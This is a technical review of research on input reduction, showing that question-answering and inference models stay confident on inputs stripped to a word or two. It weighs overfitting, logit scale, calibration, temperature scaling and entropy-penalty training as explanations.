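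Input reduction first removes the team's name, the only word that tells a reader whether to choose San Jose State or Stanford. The model's confidence in the first word of the answer then rises. A person could now only guess between the two places, but the model's confidence never falls more than 0.01 below its starting value as more words are removed.

In all three tasks that Feng and colleagues studied, confidence never fell more than 0.05 below its original value at any point on the path for about 80% of validation examples.

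They also used the example to argue that reduced inputs differ from the random-noise images that can fool image classifiers. They did not regard "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" as an outlier, because it looks much like an ordinary question with a word missing. Elsewhere in the paper, they call reduced inputs outliers. Each description fits part of the reduction path, which starts close to ordinary questions but can end at a lone "did", which is unlike anything in the training data. The Broncos example is harder to dismiss as a result of unusual input, because the model already ignores a crucial word while the question is still nearly normal.

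### Results on three tasks

The reading-comprehension model was DrQA, a network without language-model pretraining, and its questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the second task, SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. This task used the Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching model, which processes sentences with a recurrent network. The third task, VQA, is to answer questions about photographs.

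Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, photograph or premise intact. To see what people could infer from the remaining words, they drew 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly, then showed the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Average words left | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
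| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 77.4% | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI | 85.7% | 1.50 | 69% | 47% |
| VQA | 61.6% | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

(People's scores on SQuAD are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The SNLI scores average the three labels equally.)

The drop in people's accuracy on SNLI varied widely by label. For entailment pairs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, which is worse than guessing among three labels. For neutral pairs, it hardly changed (55.4% to 52.7%), probably because "neutral" is a natural choice when the hypothesis contains too little information. For contradictions, it fell from 76.2% to 60.6%, and some reduced examples remained easy. In one, the premise describes a man adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" is reduced to "sleeping". A person can still see the contradiction, so not every reduced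 input is nonsense.

How far confidence fell also varied. When "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing", confidence in a contradiction fell from 0.977 to 0.706. When "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", confidence in "yellow" fell only from 0.827 to 0.819.

### The checkpoint test

Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers overfit their loss late in training, which suggested that overfitting might explain why models stay confident on reduced inputs. To test this, Feng and colleagues ran the beam-search version of input reduction on DrQA after every epoch of training. At each epoch, the questions shrank to lengths comparable to those reached with the fully trained model, "while maintaining model confidence".

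As an argument against overfitting, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If overfitting late in training caused the model to keep its answers on stripped questions, checkpoints from before the overfitting would behave better. Their reduced questions would be longer, or they would be less confident about them.
2. Checkpoints from every epoch produced reduced questions of comparable length and maintained their confidence.
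3. Some of these checkpoints came from before the overfitting.
4. Therefore, overfitting late in training is not the main cause.

Feng and colleagues concluded that the behaviour has two causes. They say that the model becomes highly confident, mainly at the end of training, and that its confidence is insensitive to drastic changes in the input. They also call the behaviour "a direct result of maximum likelihood training with neural networks". The checkpoint test cannot establish that, because every checkpoint came from maximum-likelihood training and no other kind of training was compared.

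The paper gives no figures for individual epochs, so it is hard to judge whether the reduced lengths were stable across epochs. An average of 2.5 words at the first epoch would support the conclusion much better than an average of 4, but a reader could call either "comparable" to 2.27. The paper also doesn't give DrQA's validation loss at each epoch, so the third premise rests on an analogy with image classifiers. The test covered one model and one dataset, although the paper includes working models for two other tasks.

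The earliest checkpoint also came fairly late. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, later trained DrQA for 35 epochs on 86,588 SQuAD questions in batches of 32. At that batch size, the first epoch takes about 2,700 updates. By the end of that epoch, a model may have learned most of what it will learn about which words in a question matter. If its insensitivity to the other words developed during those updates, a comparison between epochs would not detect the change.

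Another result in the paper indirectly supports the conclusion. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI inputs for each label and gave them to a second model, the Decomposable Attention Model, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. It made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. Because the second model was trained separately and has a different design, this agreement is probably not caused by accidents in the last epochs of one training run. However, both models were fully trained, so they could have overfitted in similar ways.

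### What larger logits can change

The first premise of the argument has a more serious problem than missing figures, one that Feng and colleagues do not discuss. If late training only made the logits larger, the reduced inputs would not become shorter, by the definition of their algorithm. The overfitting account therefore predicts similar lengths at early and late checkpoints.

Take a model with two labels. Its confidence in the predicted label depends only on m, the gap between the two logits. Dividing the logits by any positive number T gives

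$$f(S)[y] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

This always increases with m, so the deletion that leaves the largest gap also leaves the highest confidence at every T. The model keeps its label as long as m is positive, which doesn't depend on T either. With exact importance scores, the algorithm therefore deletes the same words in the same order and stops at the same point at every T.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "the plot was dull" as negative, with a logit gap of 2.0. Deleting "the", "plot", "was" or "dull" would leave gaps of 1.8, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.4, which correspond to confidences of 0.86, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.60. The algorithm deletes "plot". If all the logits were a quarter as large, the confidences would be 0.61, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.52, and it would still delete "plot". The whole path might look like this:

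| Words left | Logit gap | Confidence | With logits divided by 4 | With logits multiplied by 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the plot was dull | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| the was dull | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| was dull | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.992 |
| was | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| (nothing) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the probability of the original label is below one half at all three scales, so the reduced input is "was" in each case. An early checkpoint with small logits would give "was" a confidence of 0.54, and a late one with large logits would give it 0.89. Comparing only the lengths of the reduced inputs would show no difference between the two checkpoints.

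With two labels, the gradient shortcut also gives the same order, because dividing the logits by T multiplies every word's score by the same positive number. The exception is when the confidence is so close to 1 that all the scores round to zero.

With three or more labels, scaling the logits can change which words the algorithm deletes. Suppose a model predicts "contradiction". Deleting one word would leave that label's logit 2.0 above each of the others, and deleting a different word would leave it 1.5 above "neutral" and 6 above "entailment". The resulting confidences are 0.79 and 0.82, so the algorithm deletes the second word. If the logits double, the confidences become 0.965 and 0.953, and it deletes the first word instead. At large scales the choice depends only on the gap to the second-highest label, whereas at smaller scales the gaps to the other labels also matter.

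This matters for DrQA, which chooses among all the words of a paragraph, about 137 on average in SQuAD. Even so, scale can affect only the route the search takes. Rescaling the logits doesn't change which one is largest, so it doesn't change whether a particular set of words keeps the original label. The shortest set that keeps the label is therefore the same at every scale, for any number of labels, and an exhaustive search would always find it. The route probably makes little difference in practice, since Longpre and colleagues found that beams wider than three rarely changed the result.

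A related method for images, by contrast, depends on the scale of the logits. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's confidence in its original label above a fixed threshold, such as 0.99. With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 requires a logit gap of about 4.6. If training doubled all the logits, a set of pixels that previously gave a gap of 2.3 would pass. The sets would therefore shrink late in training even if the classifier had learned nothing new about which pixels matter.

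On CIFAR-10, their pixel sets averaged less than 5% of the image at the 0.99 threshold, and three kinds of network were slightly more confident on a selected 5% of the pixels than on the full image. They studied finished networks, so it is unknown how much of this comes from large logits. Their method would detect the effect of growing logits well, but it would do a poor job of separating growing logits from other changes.

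By the rescaling argument, larger logits can raise DrQA's confidence in an answer, but they cannot explain why two words of the question are enough to preserve that answer. If early checkpoints really did produce equally short questions, other changes late in training, such as a better fit to individual training examples, do not explain it either. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that the model is insensitive to most of its input from early in training.

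Larger logits could still explain why the model is so confident about the two words. The phrase "maintaining model confidence" doesn't rule this out, because it may mean only that each checkpoint was about as confident on reduced questions as on full ones. For example, an earlier checkpoint could have a confidence of 0.55 on both, and a later one 0.95 on both. In a two-label model, if the logit gap is the same before and after reduction, confidence is maintained whatever the scale of the logits. We would need the actual confidences at each epoch to know whether an earlier checkpoint was less confident.

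### Answers that survive by construction

Calling a model overconfident on reduced inputs also needs care, because reduction never changes the model's answer and so cannot lower its accuracy against the original labels. In the comparison with people, the researchers used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy was 100% on both the original and the reduced inputs. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 on such a set would count as underconfident by the usual definition.

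The Broncos question shows what this measurement leaves out. If the dataset also contained a question about where the Panthers practised, worded identically except for the team's name, removing the name would make the two questions the same, and the model could give only one answer. If it answered "Stanford University" with a confidence of 0.9, it would be right about the Broncos and wrong about the Panthers. Its accuracy on the pair would be 50%, so it would be overconfident by 0.4 in the ordinary sense.

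Input reduction only makes deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged, so it would never record the error. Deleting the name from the Panthers question would change the answer, so the algorithm would keep the name or stop. Feng and colleagues call the model overconfident relative to what a person could infer from the remaining words, which for this question is about even odds. People's scores are a rough guide to how much can be inferred, but a model may do better if it has learned regularities in a dataset that its human testers don't know.

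A comparison by Longpre and colleagues shows the size of the selection effect. A fine-tuned BERT model had an F1 score of 87.7 on SQuAD and, by construction, the same score on its own reduced questions. On questions cut to the same lengths by deleting random words, it scored 26.4.

To measure overconfidence directly, one can delete words by a rule that ignores the model's predictions, then compare confidence with accuracy. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) applied such rules to recent language models, for example by removing every noun. Deleting words this way can lower accuracy, and in this study it did. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose pairs were written to defeat strong models, they kept between 14% and 29%. The study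 reports accuracy but not calibration, and it compares finished models rather than earlier checkpoints.

### Models that have barely started learning

A checkpoint from the first few hundred updates might produce very short reduced inputs only because it gives every input the same label, which it would keep even with all the words removed.

In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on small numbers of examples. Before fine-tuning, both models labelled nearly every film review in the test set as positive and were right about half the time. After nine training examples, BERT's accuracy was 60%, but its negative predictions relied on common words unrelated to the task. Words like "bad" and "good" began to influence its predictions only after about ten times as many examples,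 when accuracy reached 85%.

These models differ in how much data they saw, not in how long they trained, but the early part of an ordinary fine-tuning run may well follow a similar course. Reduced inputs could then start almost empty, grow longer as the model learns to use the words, and perhaps shorten again. Checkpoints saved once per epoch would show only the last part of this.

A finished model can also fall back on a default answer when its input is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that GPT-4o's most common label made up 38% of its answers on MNLI, and 65% after the nouns were removed. Examples that already had the default label could be reduced to very little without changing the prediction. Breaking down the reduced lengths by label would reveal this effect, which the average alone would not show.

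### Later work on checkpoints and stripped inputs

No later study appears to have repeated the checkpoint test. The closest is by Longpre and colleagues, who varied the architecture, pretraining and training data but analysed only final models. With a retrained DrQA, they reduced SQuAD questions to an average of 2.04 words, compared with 2.27 in the original experiments. They used exact importance scores, which may explain the slightly shorter questions.

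*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models, whose users often put several worked examples in a prompt. The researchers deleted as much of the prompt as they could while preserving the meaning of the output. Across 12 combinations of model and sampling temperature, they removed 65% of the characters on average, and they could remove the most from prompts for the two largest models. Much of the deleted text may have been redundant, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than a model's answer to the single word "did". These experiments also used finished models.

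Earlier checkpoints often do better on other kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three types of language model as text classifiers, using three random seeds, and saved them at intervals between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. They tested how well various scores, some based on the output probabilities and some on the hidden layers, separated texts like the training data from texts from other sources. For almost all the scores and models, longer training made the separation worse.

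Similarly, *Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports that an image classifier detects unfamiliar images better at a stage midway through training than at the end, although it is less accurate on familiar images at that stage. Earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images. These findings are compatible because the earlier studies compared different architectures, whereas *Unleashing Mask* compares stages of a single network.

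These results make Feng and colleagues' finding more surprising, but they do not contradict it. A text from another source differs from the training data in topic and vocabulary, whereas a reduced question consists of words the model has seen many times, next to a paragraph of the usual kind. Detecting an unfamiliar topic and detecting that a crucial word is missing could be separate abilities, and late training might damage the first without affecting the second.

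*Average of Pruning* (2023) found overfitting in the detection of unfamiliar images, and also found that detection results can change sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Comparing a few checkpoints from one run could therefore mislead in either direction.

### A replication that could settle it

A better test would start with a version of DrQA trained as in 2018, to check the original result, and add a pretrained model such as BERT. At least one task should have two labels, because the rescaling argument is exact in that case. The open-source library TextAttack implements input reduction, but its code includes a constraint that protects common function words from changes. A replication would have to switch this constraint off, since words like "did" are often all that remains after reduction.

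The checkpoints should be densest at the beginning. One could save the model before training, then each time the number of updates doubles during the first epoch, and once per epoch after that. Measuring accuracy, NLL and ECE on ordinary validation data at each checkpoint would show when loss overfitting begins, which the original test had to assume. Training with several random seeds would guard against the instability found in image classifiers.

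Any comparison between checkpoints has to control for accuracy, because an early checkpoint answers fewer questions correctly, and those are likely to be the easier ones, which might also need fewer words. The simplest control is to compare two checkpoints only on questions that both answer correctly. A stronger control is to train one model repeatedly on a small dataset and another on a much larger one, as Carrell and colleagues did with images, and to compare them when they are equally accurate but only one has overfitted.

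The researchers should report the length of the reduced questions and the model's confidence separately. Length shows how few words preserve the answer, and growing logits can hardly affect it. For confidence, they should report the average on full and on reduced questions at each checkpoint, before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to that checkpoint on ordinary validation data. If late checkpoints are more confident on reduced questions only because all their logits are larger, temperature scaling should remove most of the difference.

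Every checkpoint should also be tested on the same stripped questions. The result of input reduction depends on the model it runs on, so the first and last checkpoints might be confident about different fragments. Two fixed sets of questions would avoid this, one reduced with the final model and one shortened by a rule that doesn't depend on the model, such as deleting all names. Accuracy can fall on the second set, so that set would also provide an ordinary measure of overconfidence.

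The test needs a modest amount of compute. Completely reducing an 11-word question, with exact scores and no beam, takes at most 66 runs of the model. For 2,000 questions, 50 checkpoints and three seeds, that is about 20 million runs of a network with 31.5 million parameters. Longpre and colleagues trained DrQA in about ten and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

If reduced questions are already short once the model has learned the task, and the difference in confidence between full and reduced questions stays about the same after temperature scaling, then Feng and colleagues were right and an earlier checkpoint offers no protection. If reduced questions are short at every epoch but the model grows more confident on them, even after scaling, then late training adds to a weakness that was already there. For the overfitting account to hold, reduced questions would have to be clearly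 longer at accurate early checkpoints and shrink as the validation loss rises. This would contradict the 2018 result, unless the lengths that looked comparable then were in fact different.

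## Other explanations for confident answers on reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues reported that reduced questions are already short early in training. If so, late overfitting cannot be the cause. Several other explanations could hold at every epoch. Maximum likelihood does not penalise high confidence on inputs outside the training data, so a network's behaviour on those inputs may depend on its design. The models may have had too little pretraining, or may have learned shortcuts from biased datasets. The remaining words may also carry real information that people cannot use.

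### Confidence far from the training data

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the term "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the training classes. Feng and colleagues count their reduced inputs among them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave images of random noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever a model gave some class a probability above 0.5:

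| Model | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

(In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF, or radial basis function, network bases its outputs on how close an input is to certain reference points.)

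Overfitting probably doesn't cause the errors in softmax regression, because the model's single linear layer has 7,850 parameters, too few to memorise most of the labels for 60,000 training digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to linearity. A linear model's logits grow with distance from the data, so an input far enough away gets an extreme prediction.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a similar result for deep networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, the network's logits are a linear function of the input $x$ plus a constant, $Vx + a$.

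Suppose someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α. The input moves outwards in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the logits of labels k and j is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for label k. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every x one label's lead over all the others grows in proportion to α, and its confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. With two labels and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence reaches 0.99 at α ≈ 9.2, and with a temperature of 2 it reaches 0.99 at α ≈ 18.4.

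The theorem applies regardless of how the network got its weights, so it covers the final model, a checkpoint from the first epoch, and even almost any random starting weights. Late training can still change the distance at which high confidence begins. Doubling the logits in the example above halves the distance at which the confidence reaches 0.99.

Maximum-likelihood training alone is not enough to cause the problem either. Hein and colleagues also proved that an RBF network trained with cross-entropy gives each of K labels a probability close to 1/K far from the data, because every term in its logits approaches zero with distance. The loss does not determine the outputs there, so they depend on the architecture. However, RBF networks are not a practical replacement. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that they generalise poorly because their units respond only near particular points.

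### From distant noise to missing words

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It applies even less to text, because there are only finitely many questions of a given maximum length, and deleting words does not scale anything up. DrQA is also not a pure ReLU network. It passes the words through a recurrent layer whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, which prevents the unlimited growth the theorem relies on.

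Linearity is also a weaker explanation near the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to cause an error. Ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

How networks behave just outside their training data may be a better guide to reduced questions. In *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained five kinds of image network on samples of 5,000 images. For each training image, they found the distance to the nearest image with a different label, then tested random points at various fractions of that distance. The average probability of the training image's label stayed close to 1 out to about 0.2 or 0.3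 of the distance, even for networks trained on random labels.

They also compared checkpoints on CIFAR-10. Several of the networks had similar regions of high confidence after 50 epochs, and the results at epoch 250 were nearly the same as at epoch 500. The networks with the most uniform confidence had reached zero training error. This high confidence therefore seems to come from fitting the training labels, as the overfitting account suggests, but it can develop early. Someone who compared only epochs 250 and 500 would see little difference and might wrongly conclude that fitting the labels did not contribute to the high confidence.

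Adding slight random noise to an image usually leaves the correct label unchanged, so high confidence in that label is reasonable. But deleting the team name "Broncos" removes the information that decides the answer, so the image experiment does not show why a model's answer would depend so little on the name.

Language models can also be confident when all the words are present but the sentence has lost its meaning. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) found that models related to BERT still made high-confidence predictions on incoherent text, including sentences whose words had been drastically reordered.

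### Pretraining, random seeds and datasets

Longpre and colleagues tested whether poor calibration, too little pretraining or dataset bias could explain why models answer reduced questions confidently. They trained question-answering models on six datasets and reduced 2,000 questions from each. If DrQA's reduced questions were short because it lacked pretraining, the pretrained models BERT and XLNet should need noticeably more words. On SQuAD, BERT kept 2.32 tokens on average and XLNet 2.65, compared with 2.04 for DrQA. On the other five datasets, the averages for the two pretrained models ranged from 1.05 to 2.55.

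These questions made little sense to people. In a test with 100 examples of each kind, people gave exactly the right answer to 32% of the questions reduced with BERT and 26% of those reduced with XLNet, compared with 17% of questions shortened to the same length at random and 82.3% of the originals.

The pretrained models trained on the question-answering data for only two epochs, so prolonged overfitting is unlikely to have caused their short reduced questions. However, a fine-tuned model's validation loss can start to rise within the first epoch.

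BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of SQuAD cases. Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence against the calibration explanation, because earlier studies had found pretrained models to be better calibrated than older ones, including on data from other sources. The result shows that good calibration on ordinary questions does little to prevent high confidence on reduced ones. But Feng and colleagues had attributed the confident answers to inaccurate uncertainty on reduced inputs, and BERT's higher confidence with most of the question removed is an example of this.

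Longpre and colleagues then checked how much the remaining words depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They measured overlap with a version of Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the two questions combined. For example, "What won due to" and "What won" have an overlap of 50%. Reduced questions from models trained on SQuAD with different seeds overlapped by 57.1% on average, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. The overlap between different kinds of model was 26% to 32%.

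The agreement between seeds rules out accidents of a single training run, but all ten models had trained on the same questions and could have overfitted them in the same way. The comparison across datasets is better evidence against overfitting, because memorised details of individual SQuAD questions could hardly help a model trained on NewsQA, which uses news articles. A BERT model trained on NewsQA had an F1 score of 78.2 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on questions reduced with a SQuAD model, and 22.8 on randomly shortened ones. Across all the pairs of datasets, reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap between random and full questions.

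The words that remained also overlapped across datasets, though less than across seeds. The overlap exceeded the random baseline in every BERT comparison. Longpre and colleagues report that this was true of all their comparisons, but their XLNet results include an exception. When a SQuAD model reduced questions from SearchQA, the overlap was 22.7%, against a baseline of 26.3%.

They conclude that biases specific to one dataset do not explain the behaviour, but a bias shared by all the datasets still could. Every question in their collection had an answer in the accompanying text, so the models had no examples of questions they should decline to answer. Suppose that 95 of every 100 "where" questions come with a paragraph that mentions only one place, and the other five with a paragraph that mentions two. A model that uses only the word "where" from the question and picks a place from the paragraph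 would be right about 97.5% of the time. It could be well calibrated on ordinary questions, transfer to another dataset of the same kind, and give the same answer when the Broncos' name is removed from the question.

Longpre and colleagues also report that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty string, which occurred in 40% of cases. If that is right, the paragraph alone was often enough to produce the answer. But the 40% is hard to reconcile with their random baseline. Two randomly shortened versions of a question would both be empty whenever the reduced question was, so they should have matched exactly at least 40% of the time, but the reported rate is 0.9%. The comparison may have left out empty questions, or the 40% may describe a different set.

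### Patterns that people cannot read

Longpre and colleagues suggest that reduced questions may partly reflect useful signals that people do not recognise. Carter and colleagues make a similar case for images. When people saw only the 5% of pixels on which the CIFAR-10 networks stayed confident, they classified 19.2% of the images correctly, compared with about 94% of full images.

To find out whether the selected pixels carried real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image. On test images reduced in the same way, these networks were at most about one percentage point less accurate than networks trained and tested on full images. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels contain statistical patterns that hold across the dataset, so the original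 networks' confidence is not just a calibration error.

The selection itself may account for some of this accuracy. The original network's predicted class determines which pixels are kept, and that class is usually correct. A new network could learn to recognise the prediction from the arrangement of the remaining pixels, even if their colours carried little information about the object. It would then be about as accurate as the network that chose the pixels, which roughly matches the experimental result.

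The pixel subsets also transferred badly between networks trained on full images. One 18-layer ResNet classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but a second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Reduced questions transferred much better, perhaps because there are fewer ways to shorten a question. An 11-word question has only 55 possible pairs of words, while there are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. Pretraining and the intact paragraph probably also help reduced questions transfer.

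Some of the patterns seem to do harm. Carter and colleagues found that networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly, even though they were less confident on the full misclassified images. With a fifth of the pixels randomly dropped during training and testing, the networks needed more pixels to be confident. Dropping pixels lowered a 20-layer ResNet's accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised its accuracy on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

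### Training for uncertainty

If the problem is that the loss leaves confidence on reduced inputs unconstrained, adding a term for those inputs should help. Feng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first sum is the usual log-likelihood on ordinary examples. The second is the entropy of the model's outputs on reduced versions $\tilde{x}$ of the training inputs, and λ sets its weight. After fine-tuning, the researchers ran input reduction again on the validation examples and repeated the test with people:

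| Task | Model's accuracy | Average words left | People's score on reduced inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 77.4% → 78.0% | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7% → 85.7% | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47% → 49% |
| VQA | 61.6% → 61.5% | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6% → 51.9% |

The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. The improvement was largest on SQuAD and small on SNLI, where people's accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 52.7% to 50.5%.

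The researchers ran input reduction again on the fine-tuned models, so the models could not pass just by recognising the old fragments. The result shows that a different objective can change the behaviour without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. But a penalty on confidence might work whatever caused the behaviour, so the result does not identify the cause.

As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. This neither raised accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer, probably because random deletion seldom produces the fragments on which a model is confident, whereas input reduction searches for them.

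Experiments with images suggest the same conclusion. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on random noise until it made no errors on such noise, but it still failed on noise that they had adjusted slightly to raise the probability of a class. Hein and colleagues found that a network trained to have low confidence on noise images still had high confidence on other images close to them. Their stronger method searches around each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to have low confidence there. This lowered confidence on both noise and images from unrelated datasets.

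Longpre and colleagues tested whether models that need longer, more readable questions also generalise better. They applied a version of the entropy penalty to BERT from the start of fine-tuning, using equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions. People could then answer 43.5% of the reduced questions exactly, up from 32%. But the models' average F1 score fell by 0.2 points on new questions from the training source and by 2.7 on questions from other sources. It also fell by 0.6 on SQuAD questions with misleading sentences added to the paragraphs.

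The averages hide large differences between training sets. Models trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points on other sources, while those trained on SQuAD lost 1.5 (95% confidence interval ±2.3) and gained 3.1 points on the misleading paragraphs.

Longpre and colleagues see the average loss as a hint that the penalty removes useful signals, but the loss might also come from training on two conflicting goals. Applying the same penalty to randomly shortened questions would help separate these explanations. The penalty was meant to make the model unsure when a question lacks the necessary information, and F1 doesn't reward this. Someone who wanted the model to flag incomplete questions might accept a loss of 2.7 points.

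### Why one temperature cannot fix it

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence with much less computation than retraining, but it divides the logits by the same number for every input. Suppose a model with two labels has a logit gap of 2.2, and therefore a confidence of 0.90, on both a full question and its reduced version. The model is right on 90% of such full questions, but the reduced version justifies a confidence of no more than 0.50. The two have the same confidence at any temperature. A temperature of about 5.4, for example, lowers it to 0.60 on both.

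Adding reduced questions to the data used to fit the temperature would not help either. If half the questions were full, with 90% accuracy, and half were reduced, with 50% accuracy, the best temperature would give every question a confidence of 0.70. Overall accuracy would also be 70%, so the ECE would be zero. Yet the model would be underconfident by 0.20 on the full questions and overconfident by 0.20 on the reduced ones.

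If a two-label model is more confident on a reduced question than on the full one, it stays more confident on the reduced question at every temperature, by the same rescaling argument that applies to input reduction.

Chidambaram and Ge proved that temperature scaling can fail even on ordinary data and with a temperature chosen using the true probabilities. In their simplest example, k classes lie along a line in overlapping pairs. Where two classes overlap, each has a true probability of 1/2. A network that fits every training label can be nearly certain of one of them throughout a small neighbourhood of each training point. Its logit for the other class is then no higher than for classes that never occur there. Raising the temperature moves probability from the favoured class to all the others equally.

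With 100 classes, the second class therefore gets a probability of at most about 0.01, when it should have 0.50. The proof assumes that the network has fitted its training labels and is confident around them, so an earlier checkpoint might not have the problem. Changing the training can also prevent it. Chidambaram and Ge proved that a version of Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of examples and their labels, can do much better on such data.

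### Earlier checkpoints on unfamiliar inputs

*Unleashing Mask* offers evidence that late training can raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs without any overfitting of the loss. On CIFAR-10, detection of unfamiliar images was best partway through training, at around epoch 60. After that, both the training loss and the test loss kept falling. The network became more confident on CIFAR-10 images, but also on images from other sources, and the two groups became harder to separate.

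The researchers attribute this to unusual training images. The images that the network still misclassified at epoch 60 looked less typical of their classes, and learning them seemed to make the network accept a wider range of inputs. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because learning the unusual images still improved test accuracy.

Stopping early by the usual criterion, best accuracy, therefore does not find the better checkpoint. With a DenseNet, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images wrongly accepted 38.3% of unfamiliar ones using the final network and 37.8% using the checkpoint with the best accuracy. With a wide ResNet and a different detection score, early stopping raised this share from 60.1% to 65.1%.

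Their method raises a finished network's training loss back to an estimate of its earlier level, so that the network forgets some of the unusual images. This lowered the DenseNet's false acceptances to 33.7%, while its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.8%. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100, where false acceptances fell from 78.5% to 74.1% but accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared pretrained language models with their fine-tuned versions on eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Before fine-tuning, the models were nearly perfect at detecting text from a different domain, and much better than the fine-tuned versions. The detection method measures distances between the models' internal representations of texts. It does not use confidence in an answer, and a model that has not yet learned the task has no meaningful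 answer to be confident in. The result suggests that a model can represent a text as unfamiliar even if its output probabilities do not reflect this.

None of these comparisons used inputs with missing words, but they make it plausible that confidence on reduced questions rises during training, even if the questions are equally short at every epoch and the validation loss never rises.

### Recent language models on stripped prompts

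Studies of stripped prompts in 2026 mostly aimed to reduce computing costs, so they measured the quality of the answers but not confidence. The most relevant, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. It first removed function words such as "the" and "of", then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and then the verbs too. At the strictest level, it kept only the first 15 of the remaining words.

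Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in some cases to below 10%. These models therefore depend on much of the question, as those tested by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did. It is uncertain how much of the drop came from removing words, because the limit on answer length also shrank with each level of removal, from 400 tokens to 20.

With only the function words missing, three of the four commercial models gave longer answers than before, by 10 to 18 tokens on average. The extra length could come from working out what the question meant, or from expressing doubt about it. The study did not measure which. (Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, cut prompts to between 4% and 25% of their original length with little change in the meaning of the output, but they had a language model rewrite the prompts so that they still made sense.)

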